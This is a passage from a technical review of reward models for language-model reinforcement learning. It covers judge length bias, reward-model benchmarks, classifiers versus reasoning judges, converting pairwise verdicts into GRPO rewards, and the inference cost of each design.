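Xu, Zeng and colleagues checked the result on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Every value of c fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Statistical software will still return an estimate if the developer gives it a prior, an assumption about which values are likely. The usual prior in effect assumes that quality is unrelated to length. In tests where the researchers had made that true, judges had to find the five best of 30 answers, and the correction raised the share found by Llama 3.1 8B from 50% to 82%. But it made the rankings worse once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. It made no difference for the strongest judges, which showed little length bias.

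The researchers propose two ways to separate length bias from quality. A developer can collect trusted labels for at least ten items and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels, or present the same content at two lengths, so that quality stays fixed and any change in the verdict comes from the bias. The proof doesn't depend on who makes the comparisons, so it also applies to human preference data. A Bradley-Terry classifier trained on that data can't separate labelers' preference for length from their judgment of quality.

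### What the benchmarks measure

The original RewardBench has stopped being useful for strong models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that the best ones exceed 95%, and that some pairs give away the answer. In its mathematics pairs, for example, the correct and incorrect solutions mark their final answers in different formats. Newer benchmarks test different abilities:

- **RM-Bench** takes a response from one strong model and inserts errors, sometimes by changing a single word. Each response comes in a concise version, a longer version and a longer version with formatting. In its hard pairs, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.
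- **JudgeBench** asks for the correct response in difficult pairs. Style matters less, and a reward model may have to solve the problem to judge it.
- **RewardBench 2** mostly asks for the one good response out of four, so guessing scores about 25%. Its categories include factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics and safety.
- **Best-of-n tests** ask the reward model to find the best response in a longer list, or let it choose from a policy's real responses and grade the one it picks.

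*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that reward models are less accurate at picking the best response from a list than from a pair. In its best-of-n test, a model must rank the winner above every loser, and each list has at least two losers. GPT-4o was right on 81.5% of helpfulness pairs but only 63.9% of lists. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 67.5% and 36.5%. These models date from 2024, but the gap follows from the test itself, because one wrong comparison fails the whole list. List scores also predicted real best-of-n results better than pair scores did. GPT-4 supplied the benchmark's labels, which agreed with people 75 to 78% of the time, so a small difference between two models' scores means little.

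All these benchmarks measure ranking, but a reward model that ranks well can still train a poor policy. The English HelpSteer3 classifier, for instance, scored lower than the multilingual one on RM-Bench but trained the better policy.

### Results by design

The RewardBench 2 figures in the table come from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained the reasoning judge RM-NLHF. All scores are percentages.

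| Reward model | Design | Base model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, all data | Sequence classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | 78.5 | 68.9 | – |
| HelpSteer3, English data | Sequence classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.9 | 73.7 | – |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual data | Sequence classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4 | 69.4 | – |
| RLBFF, many principles | Answer-only judge | 70B model | 83.6 | 76.3 | – |
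| HelpSteer3, all data | Reasoning judge | Nemotron Super 49B | 82.7 | 75.1 | – |
| The same, average of 32 scores | Reasoning judge | Nemotron Super 49B | 84.0 | 78.6 | – |
| Judge rewarded for verdict and reasons | Reasoning judge | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.1 | 82.0 | – |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Sequence classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 79.1 |
| INF-ORM | Sequence classifier | Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | 80.7 |
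| RM-NLHF | Reasoning judge | Qwen 32B | – | – | 78.7 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | Generative judge | GPT-5 | – | – | 83.4 |

The two HelpSteer3 models marked "all data" use the same preference data but different base models. RLBFF drew on the same dataset but used its written explanations. The four models with RewardBench 2 scores have little in common in data or base model, so their scores can't show which design is better.

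Reasoning judges lead on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but it is less clear whether they lead on RewardBench 2. Guan and Du name Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a sequence classifier with only 8 billion parameters, as the top model on RewardBench 2 in 2026. The model's developers concentrated on collecting and filtering more preference data.

### Comparisons on matched data

In the best-controlled test so far, by Song and colleagues, a pairwise reasoning judge scored about six points higher than a classifier trained from the same base model on the same pairs.

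The HelpSteer3 experiments are less closely matched, but they show where a judge has an advantage. The table gives RM-Bench results for the two models trained on all the data.

| RM-Bench pairs | Sequence classifier | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics | 82.7 | 91.4 |
| Code | 66.1 | 75.0 |
| Safety | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| Hard pairs from all categories | 71.9 | 71.2 |

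The judge gained about nine points in mathematics and code and almost nothing elsewhere. Its results on the hard pairs show that it was no better at resisting an elaborate style. With the multilingual data, the classifier scored higher on these pairs, 80.0% to 75.1%. On JudgeBench, the judge led by 6.2 points when both models used all the data, but the classifier led by 0.3 points when both used only the English data.

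Wang, Zeng and colleagues first tried and failed to train the judge from the classifier's Llama model, so they switched to a model already trained to reason. The gains in mathematics and code may therefore come partly from that earlier training. A developer whose prompts are mostly ordinary conversation can't assume it will see the same gains.

RM-NLHF adds a comparison across sizes. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained this judge because such models often reach the right verdict with a flawed critique, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 26% of its correct verdicts. In training, the judge earns a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the main points of its critique match those of a human critique. Most of the 164,000 pairs had no human critique, so the researchers trained a second reward model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the judge's critiques changed.

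The table shows average accuracy on seven preference benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF, it uses 63.4%, the average of the model's seven scores, instead of the published average of 64.8%.

| Reward model | 7–8B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sequence classifier tested | 68.7 | – | 71.8 |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 | – |
| RRM | 59.0 | 70.1 | – |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 | 73.0 | – |
| Qwen judge before training | 52.1 | 66.7 | – |

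At the smallest size, the sequence classifier led every judge by at least five points. At 32 billion parameters, RM-NLHF slightly overtook a classifier more than twice as large. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that judges benefit more from size than classifiers do. But the untrained Qwen model improved by 14.6 points between the two sizes, more than any of the trained judges, so most of the benefit probably came from the base model. The classifiers' gain of three points is hard to interpret because they were Llama models from different developers, with different training data. To settle the question, someone would have to train classifiers from the same two Qwen models on the same pairs. For a developer limited to about 8 billion parameters, the results still favour a sequence classifier.

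### Whether comparing is more accurate than scoring

Pairwise input improved accuracy by only 0.6 points in the IRPM experiments, although many researchers argue that pairwise judges should be more accurate because comparing two responses is easier than scoring one.

Huang and Zhou tested the idea on submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In direct rating, the model read one abstract and scored the paper from 1 to 10. In the comparative method, it chose the better of two abstracts, with each paper compared about ten times. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss, and rescaled them to the same 1-to-10 range. On 232 papers, the two methods ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations with human reviewers' scores of 0.42 for direct rating and 0.41 for Elo.

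When the researchers applied an acceptance threshold of 6, Elo rejected 66% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while direct rating rejected only 4%. Direct rating rejected so few because GPT-4o-mini had given 97% of the papers a score between 6 and 8.

Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's threshold so that it rejected 59.5% of papers, the same share as the reviewers. This doesn't change the order of the papers. They measured agreement with the reviewers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Direct rating's kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.112, while Elo reached only 0.079 and used about four times as many calls. Elo's earlier advantage had come from where its scores lay on the scale, which was partly a result of stretching the ratings. Both kappas are low, so neither method is a good substitute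 for a reviewer.

The result matters most for developers who filter responses with a fixed threshold, since adjusting the threshold takes much less work than switching to comparisons. It is less reassuring for best-of-n, which needs a single winner, because 87 of the 232 papers in the smaller sample tied for the highest direct rating.

Guan and Du also tested best-of-n selection, comparing the Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier with a knockout in which a prompted language model chose the better of two solutions. The classifier did better in nine of the ten combinations of policy and task. Comparing answers helped more when the judge had specific aspects to consider. When selecting among GPT-5.2's answers to chess problems using the same five aspects, judging pairs solved 70% of the problems, and approving or rejecting each answer separately solved 62%. But five approve-or-reject verdicts can produce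 only six different totals, and Guan and Du broke ties at random. Some of the lead may therefore come from having fewer ties, which scoring each aspect on a finer scale might also achieve.

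## Turning scores and verdicts into rewards

GRPO needs a number for every response in the group, so a developer who uses a pairwise model or a generative judge must decide how to turn its verdicts into numbers. In one set of experiments, this decision mattered more than the choice between a classifier and a judge.

### What the rewards must preserve

The rewards should put the responses in the right order. Otherwise the update favours worse responses over better ones. The gaps between rewards matter too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, show that GRPO computes the same advantages from the rewards as it would from true quality if

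reward = b · quality + d

where b is positive. Subtracting the group mean removes d, and dividing by the standard deviation removes b. The rewards therefore need no particular unit or zero, but a response halfway between two others in quality should get a reward halfway between theirs.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a GRPO group of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score difference. The advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10.

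If a classifier gives four responses, A to D, scores of 2.1, 1.4, 1.3 and −0.8, the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 1.08, so the advantages are 1.01, 0.37, 0.28 and −1.66. If a judge instead compares every pair, its verdicts give the same order, and each response's reward is its number of wins, then the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

The win counts discard the sizes of the score gaps. B and C are nearly tied, since a score difference of 0.1 means a labeler would prefer B only about 52% of the time. Their advantages differ by 0.09 with scores but by 0.89 with win counts. C's advantage also changes sign, so training makes C less probable instead of more.

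One benefit of discarding the gaps is that a single extreme score can't distort the rest of the group. If the classifier gave D −10 instead of −0.8, the advantages of A, B and C would shrink to 0.68, 0.54 and 0.52, and training would barely distinguish between them. The win counts would stay the same.

### Accurate reward models with little spread

The third requirement is that the rewards differ enough within a group. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using *reward variance*, the variance of the rewards over a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two sampled responses. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still have almost no variance.

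Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, raise the probability of each response in proportion to its reward. If all the probable responses have nearly the same reward, these pushes almost cancel and the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient also can't grow quickly from there. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

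(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

All else equal, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The paper also proves, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model works if it gives a high reward to one good response, even if it ranks nearly everything else wrongly.

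In their main experiment, an existing reward model called ArmoRM served as the ground truth. They trained five classifiers on its labels, varying the share of preference pairs that came from the policy. They built a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order, so it was perfectly accurate but its scores had little variance. After normalising the models' scores to the same scale, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against each model, and against ArmoRM itself.

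The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate classifiers did. In the first couple of epochs, one classifier even raised it more than ArmoRM, the model that defined the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner with the classifiers and could fall.

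The classifier trained entirely on the policy's own responses had twice the variance of the one trained entirely on other models' responses (0.63 against 0.31). It was also more accurate on the policy's responses (66% against 59%) but less accurate on other models' responses (63% against 76%). An ordinary benchmark resembles the test on other models' responses, so it would have favoured the classifier that was less accurate on the policy's.

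The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One small model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most. But the true reward did not rise to match, because the model was inaccurate. A developer should check both variance and accuracy on samples from the policy they are about to train.

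### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Razin and colleagues' main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so shrinking all the gaps between rewards by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. Rewards of 1.003, 1.002, 1.001 and 1.000 would hardly change a policy trained with RLOO, but under GRPO they give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as those from the win counts above.

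Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also apply to GRPO in practice. This may be partly because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges noise along with the real differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true values in a group have a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up 1% of the reward variance. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05, noise makes up 80%. After division, both groups have the same total variance, so the second influences training as much as the first, even though most of its variance is noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives the same effect for the policy update, whose minimum squared error is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

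Token probabilities can cause this problem. Suppose a judge compares four good responses with a weak reference response and gives them winning probabilities of 0.982, 0.981, 0.980 and 0.977. Their advantages are 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. If the judge's next run gives 0.978, 0.981, 0.979 and 0.982, the advantages become −1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and 1.26. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses have swapped places, although no probability moved by more than half a percentage point.

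Averaged votes behave similarly. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend items and rewarded each response by the share of people who had named its item. If one response in a group of eight matches the choice of one person out of 40 and the rest match nobody's, the rewards are 0.025 and seven zeros. The first response gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named its item. The researchers describe this calculation as a worst case. In one run with this reward, the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. Training was stable after the researchers added a control on length.

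Rewards of 0 and 1 are safer. In a group of eight responses whose rewards aren't all the same, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of different prompts by a factor of at most 1.51.

One remedy is to leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division, not the choice of baseline, as the step that changes what training optimises. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* reports better results without the division when rewards were noisy and took many values, and little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. However, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that the division makes training more stable by stopping prompts with widely spread rewards from dominating the update. The division also helped a 2-billion-parameter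 model in the recommendation experiments.

A compromise is to add a larger constant to the standard deviation before dividing. With a constant of 0.05, the top advantage in the first run of the token-probability example falls from 1.07 to 0.04. In the group with scores from 2.1 to −0.8, it falls only from 1.01 to 0.97. The right constant depends on the scale of the rewards, so a developer should set it after measuring how much the reward changes when the judge scores the same response twice.

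### One call per response

The simplest conversion is the raw score from a classifier or a pointwise judge, which takes one call per response.

When a judge outputs its rating as a single token, the developer can calculate an expected score by multiplying each possible rating by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the judge gives one response a 10% chance of a 6, a 60% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, and gives another a 30% chance of a 6, 60% of a 7 and 10% of an 8. The most probable rating is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.2 and 6.8. Some tokenizers split "10" into two tokens, so a scale from 1 to 9 is easier to use. If the judge reasons before rating, the reasoning usually leaves one rating with nearly all the probability, and averaging several sampled ratings works better.

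For each response, a pairwise judge needs a second response to compare it with. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the policy generates a reference response by choosing its most probable token at every step. The judge compares each sampled response with this reference, and the reward is the probability of the verdict token that favors the sampled response. If the reference would score 1.0 on the classifier's scale and the judge's probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, responses A to D get rewards of 0.75, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.14. The advantages are 1.03, 0.36, 0.26 and −1.65, almost the same as those from the raw scores.

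If the policy's response always appears in the same position in the prompt, position bias affects every response in the group about equally, and subtracting the group mean removes most of it.

Reasoning weakens this method because it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Suppose the judge gives responses A to D probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.01. The advantages are then 0.59, 0.57, 0.57 and −1.73, so training pushes hard against D but barely distinguishes A from C. Wang and colleagues examined a pointwise judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, and found 88% of its probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9. Converting the probabilities to log-odds spreads out the values near 0 and 1, but it also enlarges small errors there. For example, a change from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9.

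### Rewards from comparisons within the group

The alternative is to compare the responses with each other or with several fixed opponents. The table shows each conversion applied to the same four responses, with a judge that agrees with the classifier about every pair. Judging each pair in both orders would double the judge calls for every conversion that uses comparisons.

| Conversion | Calls for n responses | Calls for 8 responses | Rewards for A, B, C, D | Advantages |
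|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | n | 8 | 2.1, 1.4, 1.3, −0.8 | 1.01, 0.37, 0.28, −1.66 |
| Expected rating | n | 8 | Depends on the judge's scale | – |
| Verdict probability against a reference | n | 8 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.57, 0.14 | 1.03, 0.36, 0.26, −1.65 |
| All pairs, number of wins | n(n − 1) ÷ 2 | 28 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| All pairs, sum of win probabilities | n(n − 1) ÷ 2 | 28 | 2.31, 1.76, 1.68, 0.26 | 1.07, 0.34, 0.23, −1.64 |
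| Next response in a circle | n | 8 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Fixed anchors | n × number of anchors | 64 with 8 anchors | 4, 3, 3, 0 | 1.00, 0.33, 0.33, −1.67 |
| One knockout | n − 1 | 7 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |
| Online DPO | 1 per pair | 1 per pair | "A is better than D" | None |

Adding up win probabilities instead of wins restores most of the information about the gaps between responses without extra computation. A developer without access to token probabilities can estimate the win probabilities by sampling the judge several times per pair and using each response's share of the votes. An overconfident judge also weakens this conversion, because its probabilities become 0 or 1 and the sums become win counts again.

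In a circle, the judge compares A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. Each response is in two comparisons, so the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the size of the group. But the result depends on the order of the responses. If the order is A, C, B, D, then A and B win twice while C and D never win, so C looks as bad as D. A judge that scores both responses suits a circle better than one that only names a winner, because the developer can average each response's two scores.

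*Anchors* are fixed responses to the same prompt, and the reward is the number of anchors a response beats. The example uses four anchors that would score 1.7, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4. No anchor lies between B and C, so they tie, but three lie between C and D, so their rewards differ by three. Anchors can therefore preserve gaps that win counts lose, provided they cover the range of quality the policy produces. If the policy improves until every response beats every anchor, all the rewards are equal and the policy stops learning from that prompt.

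A knockout gives a response one point for each match it wins. The table assumes that A meets D and B meets C in the first round. If A met B instead, B would get no points and C would get one. Repeating the knockout with new draws reduces this dependence on luck, but the winner still gets much more than the rest. Averaged over all possible draws, the rewards are 2, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The advantages are then 1.65, −0.11, −0.55 and −0.99, which puts even B, the second-best response, below the mean.

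### Win counts and token probabilities in training

Wang and colleagues compared several of these conversions in GRPO runs. They trained a sequence classifier and a pairwise reasoning judge from the same Llama model on the same 40,500 HelpSteer3 preference labels. The judge also learned from people's written explanations of those labels, so it had more information than the classifier. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, sampled eight responses to each of 7,500 prompts. A fixed reference policy wrote eight anchors for each prompt.

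The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates for a policy that reasons before it answers. Its win rate was 27.4% before reinforcement learning. The call counts follow from the method, with one call per response, pair or vote.

| Reward | Calls per prompt | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | 8 | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 8 | 31.4 | 35.8 |
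| Verdict probability, without reasoning | 8 | 32.4 | 35.1 |
| Wins over all pairs | 28 | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Wins over all pairs, eight votes each | 224 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| Anchors beaten | 64 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Anchors beaten, eight votes each | 512 | 37.5 | 41.3 |

With 3-billion-parameter reward models, switching from the classifier to the judge's token probabilities gained 0.9 points, which is well within sampling error for the benchmark's 805 prompts. Counting wins with the same judge gained another five points. The three methods ranked in the same order when the policy answered without reasoning and when Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama as the policy. The overall gain was smaller in mathematics. On MATH-500, the policy trained with the classifier scored 42.6%, compared with 44.8% for token probabilities and 45.6% for win counts.

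A win count takes 28 comparisons and a reference only eight, so the gain could come from extra computation. To check, Wang and colleagues gave the reference method as many judge calls as the win counts used. It reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, still well below the win counts' 36.4%, so the number of calls doesn't explain the gain. The reason may be that new opponents provide new evidence, while repeated comparisons with one reference can repeat the same mistake. The good results with anchors, which also provide several opponents, fit this explanation.

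If the verdicts on eight responses contain no ties or cycles, the win counts are always 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, however large or small the gaps in quality are. The counts then give only the order of the responses, although Wang and colleagues argue that they also reflect how far apart two responses are, since a much better response beats more competitors. Their method removes cycles with an approximate version of the Kemeny rule before counting wins, so it always produces these rewards. This step helps because it corrects the order, and removing it lowered the AlpacaEval result by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one.

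None of the experiments turned the classifier's own scores into ranks. If the classifier also improved with rewards of 7 to 0, the benefit would come from evenly spaced rewards, which limit the effect of noise and extreme scores, rather than from the judge. A developer who already has a classifier can run this test without extra calls to the reward model.

Wang and colleagues multiply the win counts by a constant and report that results were stable for constants from 0.05 to 0.5 but declined above 1. They attribute the decline to noise and unstable normalisation. GRPO would normally cancel the constant, but the total reward here also includes one point for using the required format. With a constant of 0.1, the scaled win counts range from 0 to 0.7, so format matters more than winning. With a constant of 10, they range from 0 to 70, and the format reward has almost no influence. This change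 in the balance between the two rewards seems a likelier cause of the decline, and the same effect applies whenever a developer adds two rewards together.

### Whether anchors save calls

Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to reduce the cost of comparing all pairs. For m responses and k anchors, anchors need fewer calls only if

m · k < m(m − 1) ÷ 2, which means k < (m − 1) ÷ 2

Anchors therefore save calls only if there are at most three for a group of eight responses, or at most seven for a group of 16. The main experiments used eight anchors for eight responses, so they needed 64 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs. Even with 16 responses, eight anchors would take 128 calls and all pairs 120. The paper describes the number of calls for all pairs of m responses as growing with m · log m, but it grows with the square of m, so a fixed number of anchors eventually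 takes fewer calls as the group gets larger.

The reported training times are hard to reconcile with these counts. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, training took 13.2 hours using win counts and 10.6 using anchors. With eight votes per comparison, anchors required 512 calls per prompt but took 11.8 hours, still less than win counts took with 28 calls. The researchers wrote the anchors in advance and ran the judge in parallel with training, but neither explains how 18 times as many calls could take less time. A developer should measure training time before choosing anchors for speed.

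There is a stronger case for drawing anchors from a fixed policy than from the current one. Anchors from the current policy improve as it improves, so a response of constant quality gets a lower reward over time. GRPO removes part of this drift because it cancels any change that affects every response in a group equally.

### Tournaments on long reports

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested knockouts on a task where single scores are particularly unreliable. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, searched the web and wrote eight long research reports for each prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family judged them against five to seven written criteria for that prompt. The researchers repeated the knockout with a new random draw each time, added up each report's points, and rescaled the totals so that the best report in the group got 1 and the worst got 0. GRPO would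 have cancelled this rescaling too if they had not also added a point for correct format.

The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks. The hours are for the first epoch, and the pointwise row is the average of five methods that score each report on its own.

| Reward | Calls per prompt | Hours | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
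| Wins over all pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the result for three knockouts after one epoch, which was six points better than all pairs with 25% fewer calls and 24% less time. After the second epoch, three knockouts were almost three points worse than all pairs, while four knockouts, which had been level with all pairs after the first, were more than four points ahead. Running more knockouts makes the reward less dependent on the draw, so there is no obvious reason for three to beat four after one epoch and lose to it after two. Each figure comes from a single training run, and these swings suggest that results vary by chance between runs as much as they differ between methods.

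The pointwise methods' scores also varied widely around their average. After two epochs, the best of these methods, which normalises each criterion separately before combining them, scored 50.7, about the same as all pairs. Comparisons therefore had less of an advantage over a well-designed pointwise reward than over the average one. The same model judged responses in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's particular preferences.

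The number of calls is a poor guide to how long a method takes. One knockout used fewer calls than pointwise scoring but took five times as long, probably in part because each comparison involves two long reports and later rounds can't start until the earlier ones finish.

### Training on the verdict itself

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids converting verdicts into rewards. In online DPO, the policy writes two responses, the judge picks one, and the policy trains on the verdict with the same loss that Mahan and colleagues used to train a judge. The loss requires no reward or group mean because it only makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. With more than two responses, a developer can train on the best and the worst, but finding them takes extra judge calls.

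A verdict alone doesn't show how clear the preference was. At the start of training, the policy is identical to its starting model, so the verdict for A over D pushes it as hard as the verdict for B over C, even though B and C are nearly tied. If the judge also gives a probability p for its verdict, the developer can weight the loss for that verdict by p and the loss for the opposite verdict by 1 − p. The initial push is then proportional to p − 0.5, which is 0.45 for A over D and 0.02 for B over C.

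*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO for training a Llama policy with 3 billion parameters. Both methods used the paper's own reasoning judges, which can score one response or compare two. DPO was offline, so the judge labeled existing pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, none of them written by the policy. For GRPO, the judge scored each of the policy's responses separately. The table gives scores on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users.

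| | DPO | GRPO, 4 responses | GRPO, 8 responses | GRPO, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.70 | 12.66 | 12.66 | 12.66 |
| 8B judge | 21.67 | 18.72 | 21.19 | 22.68 |
| 14B judge | 23.45 | 15.87 | 19.32 | 18.65 |
| Hours on four H100 GPUs | 4.1 | 16.0 | 35.4 | 88.0 |

Anugraha and colleagues conclude that DPO is generally stronger and more stable than GRPO. They suggest that the judge's scores were too poorly calibrated for GRPO, which needs meaningful gaps between scores, while DPO only needs the better response to be identified correctly. Coarse scores may have added to the problem. The judge typically rates single responses in whole numbers from 1 to 5, so a group of 16 must contain many ties.

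The results support this conclusion for the 14-billion-parameter judge but not clearly for the smaller one. With the smaller judge, GRPO scored higher than DPO when the group had 16 responses. The comparison is also uncertain because the same starting policy scored 15.70 in the DPO experiments and 12.66 in the GRPO experiments. Measured from those starting scores, GRPO improved the policy by 10.0 points with the smaller judge, and DPO improved it by 6.0. With the larger judge, DPO improved it by 7.8 points and GRPO by at most 6.7.

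DPO's speed advantage is much clearer, since GRPO with 16 responses took about 22 times as long. Online DPO would lose part of that advantage because the policy would have to generate new responses throughout training and the judge would have to compare them.

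## Calculating the inference cost

Calls to a reward model differ widely in cost, because one may only process a response while another also generates a thousand tokens about it. To estimate the cost, a developer has to count input and output tokens separately.

### Reading and generating

A language model processes all the tokens of its input, here a prompt and a response, in parallel during a phase called prefill. It generates output one token at a time, a phase called decode, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

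Both phases need about the same arithmetic per token. For each token, a dense model does one multiplication and one addition per weight, which *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) counts as two operations. A token therefore takes about twice as many operations as the model has parameters, or 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. This estimate leaves out attention, which needs more operations as the text gets longer.

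The phases differ in how they use memory. A GPU has to fetch the weights from memory before it can use them. In reading, one fetch serves every token of the text, but in generation it serves only one token of each output. The time a computation takes is roughly the larger of two numbers:

time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes fetched ÷ bytes per second)

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations and fetch about 3.3 trillion bytes per second. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at two bytes each, so fetching them takes about 5 milliseconds. Reading 1,300 tokens takes 21 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the arithmetic determines how long reading takes. Generating one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds of arithmetic, but the GPU still needs 5 milliseconds to fetch the weights. At that rate, generating 1,000 tokens takes about 5 seconds, more than 200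 times as long as reading the 1,300. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that the model Qwen3 moves about 100 times as much data per operation when generating as when reading.

Serving software reduces the waste by generating many outputs at once, so that the GPU fetches the weights once for all of them. But for every new token, the GPU also has to fetch that output's own key-value cache, which holds the internal states of its earlier tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that memory bandwidth therefore limits this step however many outputs run together.

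A sequence classifier processes its input without generating any tokens. An answer-only judge generates one token or a few, so it uses almost the same amount of compute per call, but a reasoning judge uses much more because it generates hundreds or thousands. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge in both modes. It took 0.12 seconds to give a one-token verdict and 27 seconds when it reasoned first.

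### The formula

For one training step:

tokens = prompts × calls per group × orders judged × votes × tokens per call

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × (tokens read + tokens generated)

The first line applies once to the tokens read and once to the tokens generated. "Orders judged" is 2 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and "votes" is the number of verdicts it samples for the same input. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so only those count as parameters.

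Some reward designs judge each response against a list of criteria, one at a time, so the number of judgments grows with the number of criteria. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this design on science questions with 7.5 criteria on average, which multiplies the number of judgments by 7.5.

### One training step

Suppose a step has 128 prompts of 500 tokens, and the policy generates eight responses of 800 tokens to each, for a total of 1,024 responses. A classifier processes 1,300 tokens per response, and a pairwise judge processes 2,100 tokens per comparison. The reasoning judges in the table also generate 1,000 tokens per call.

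| Method | Calls | Tokens read (millions) | Tokens generated (millions) | Operations (10¹⁵) | Minutes on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classifier | 1,024 | 1.33 | 0 | 21 | 0.4 |
| Reasoning judge, pointwise | 1,024 | 1.33 | 1.02 | 38 | 2.2 |
| Reasoning judge, circle, one order | 1,024 | 2.15 | 1.02 | 51 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning judge, circle, both orders | 2,048 | 4.30 | 2.05 | 102 | 6.0 |
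| Answer-only judge, all pairs, both orders | 7,168 | 15.1 | 0.007 | 241 | 4.0 |
| Reasoning judge, all pairs, both orders | 7,168 | 15.1 | 7.17 | 356 | 21 |
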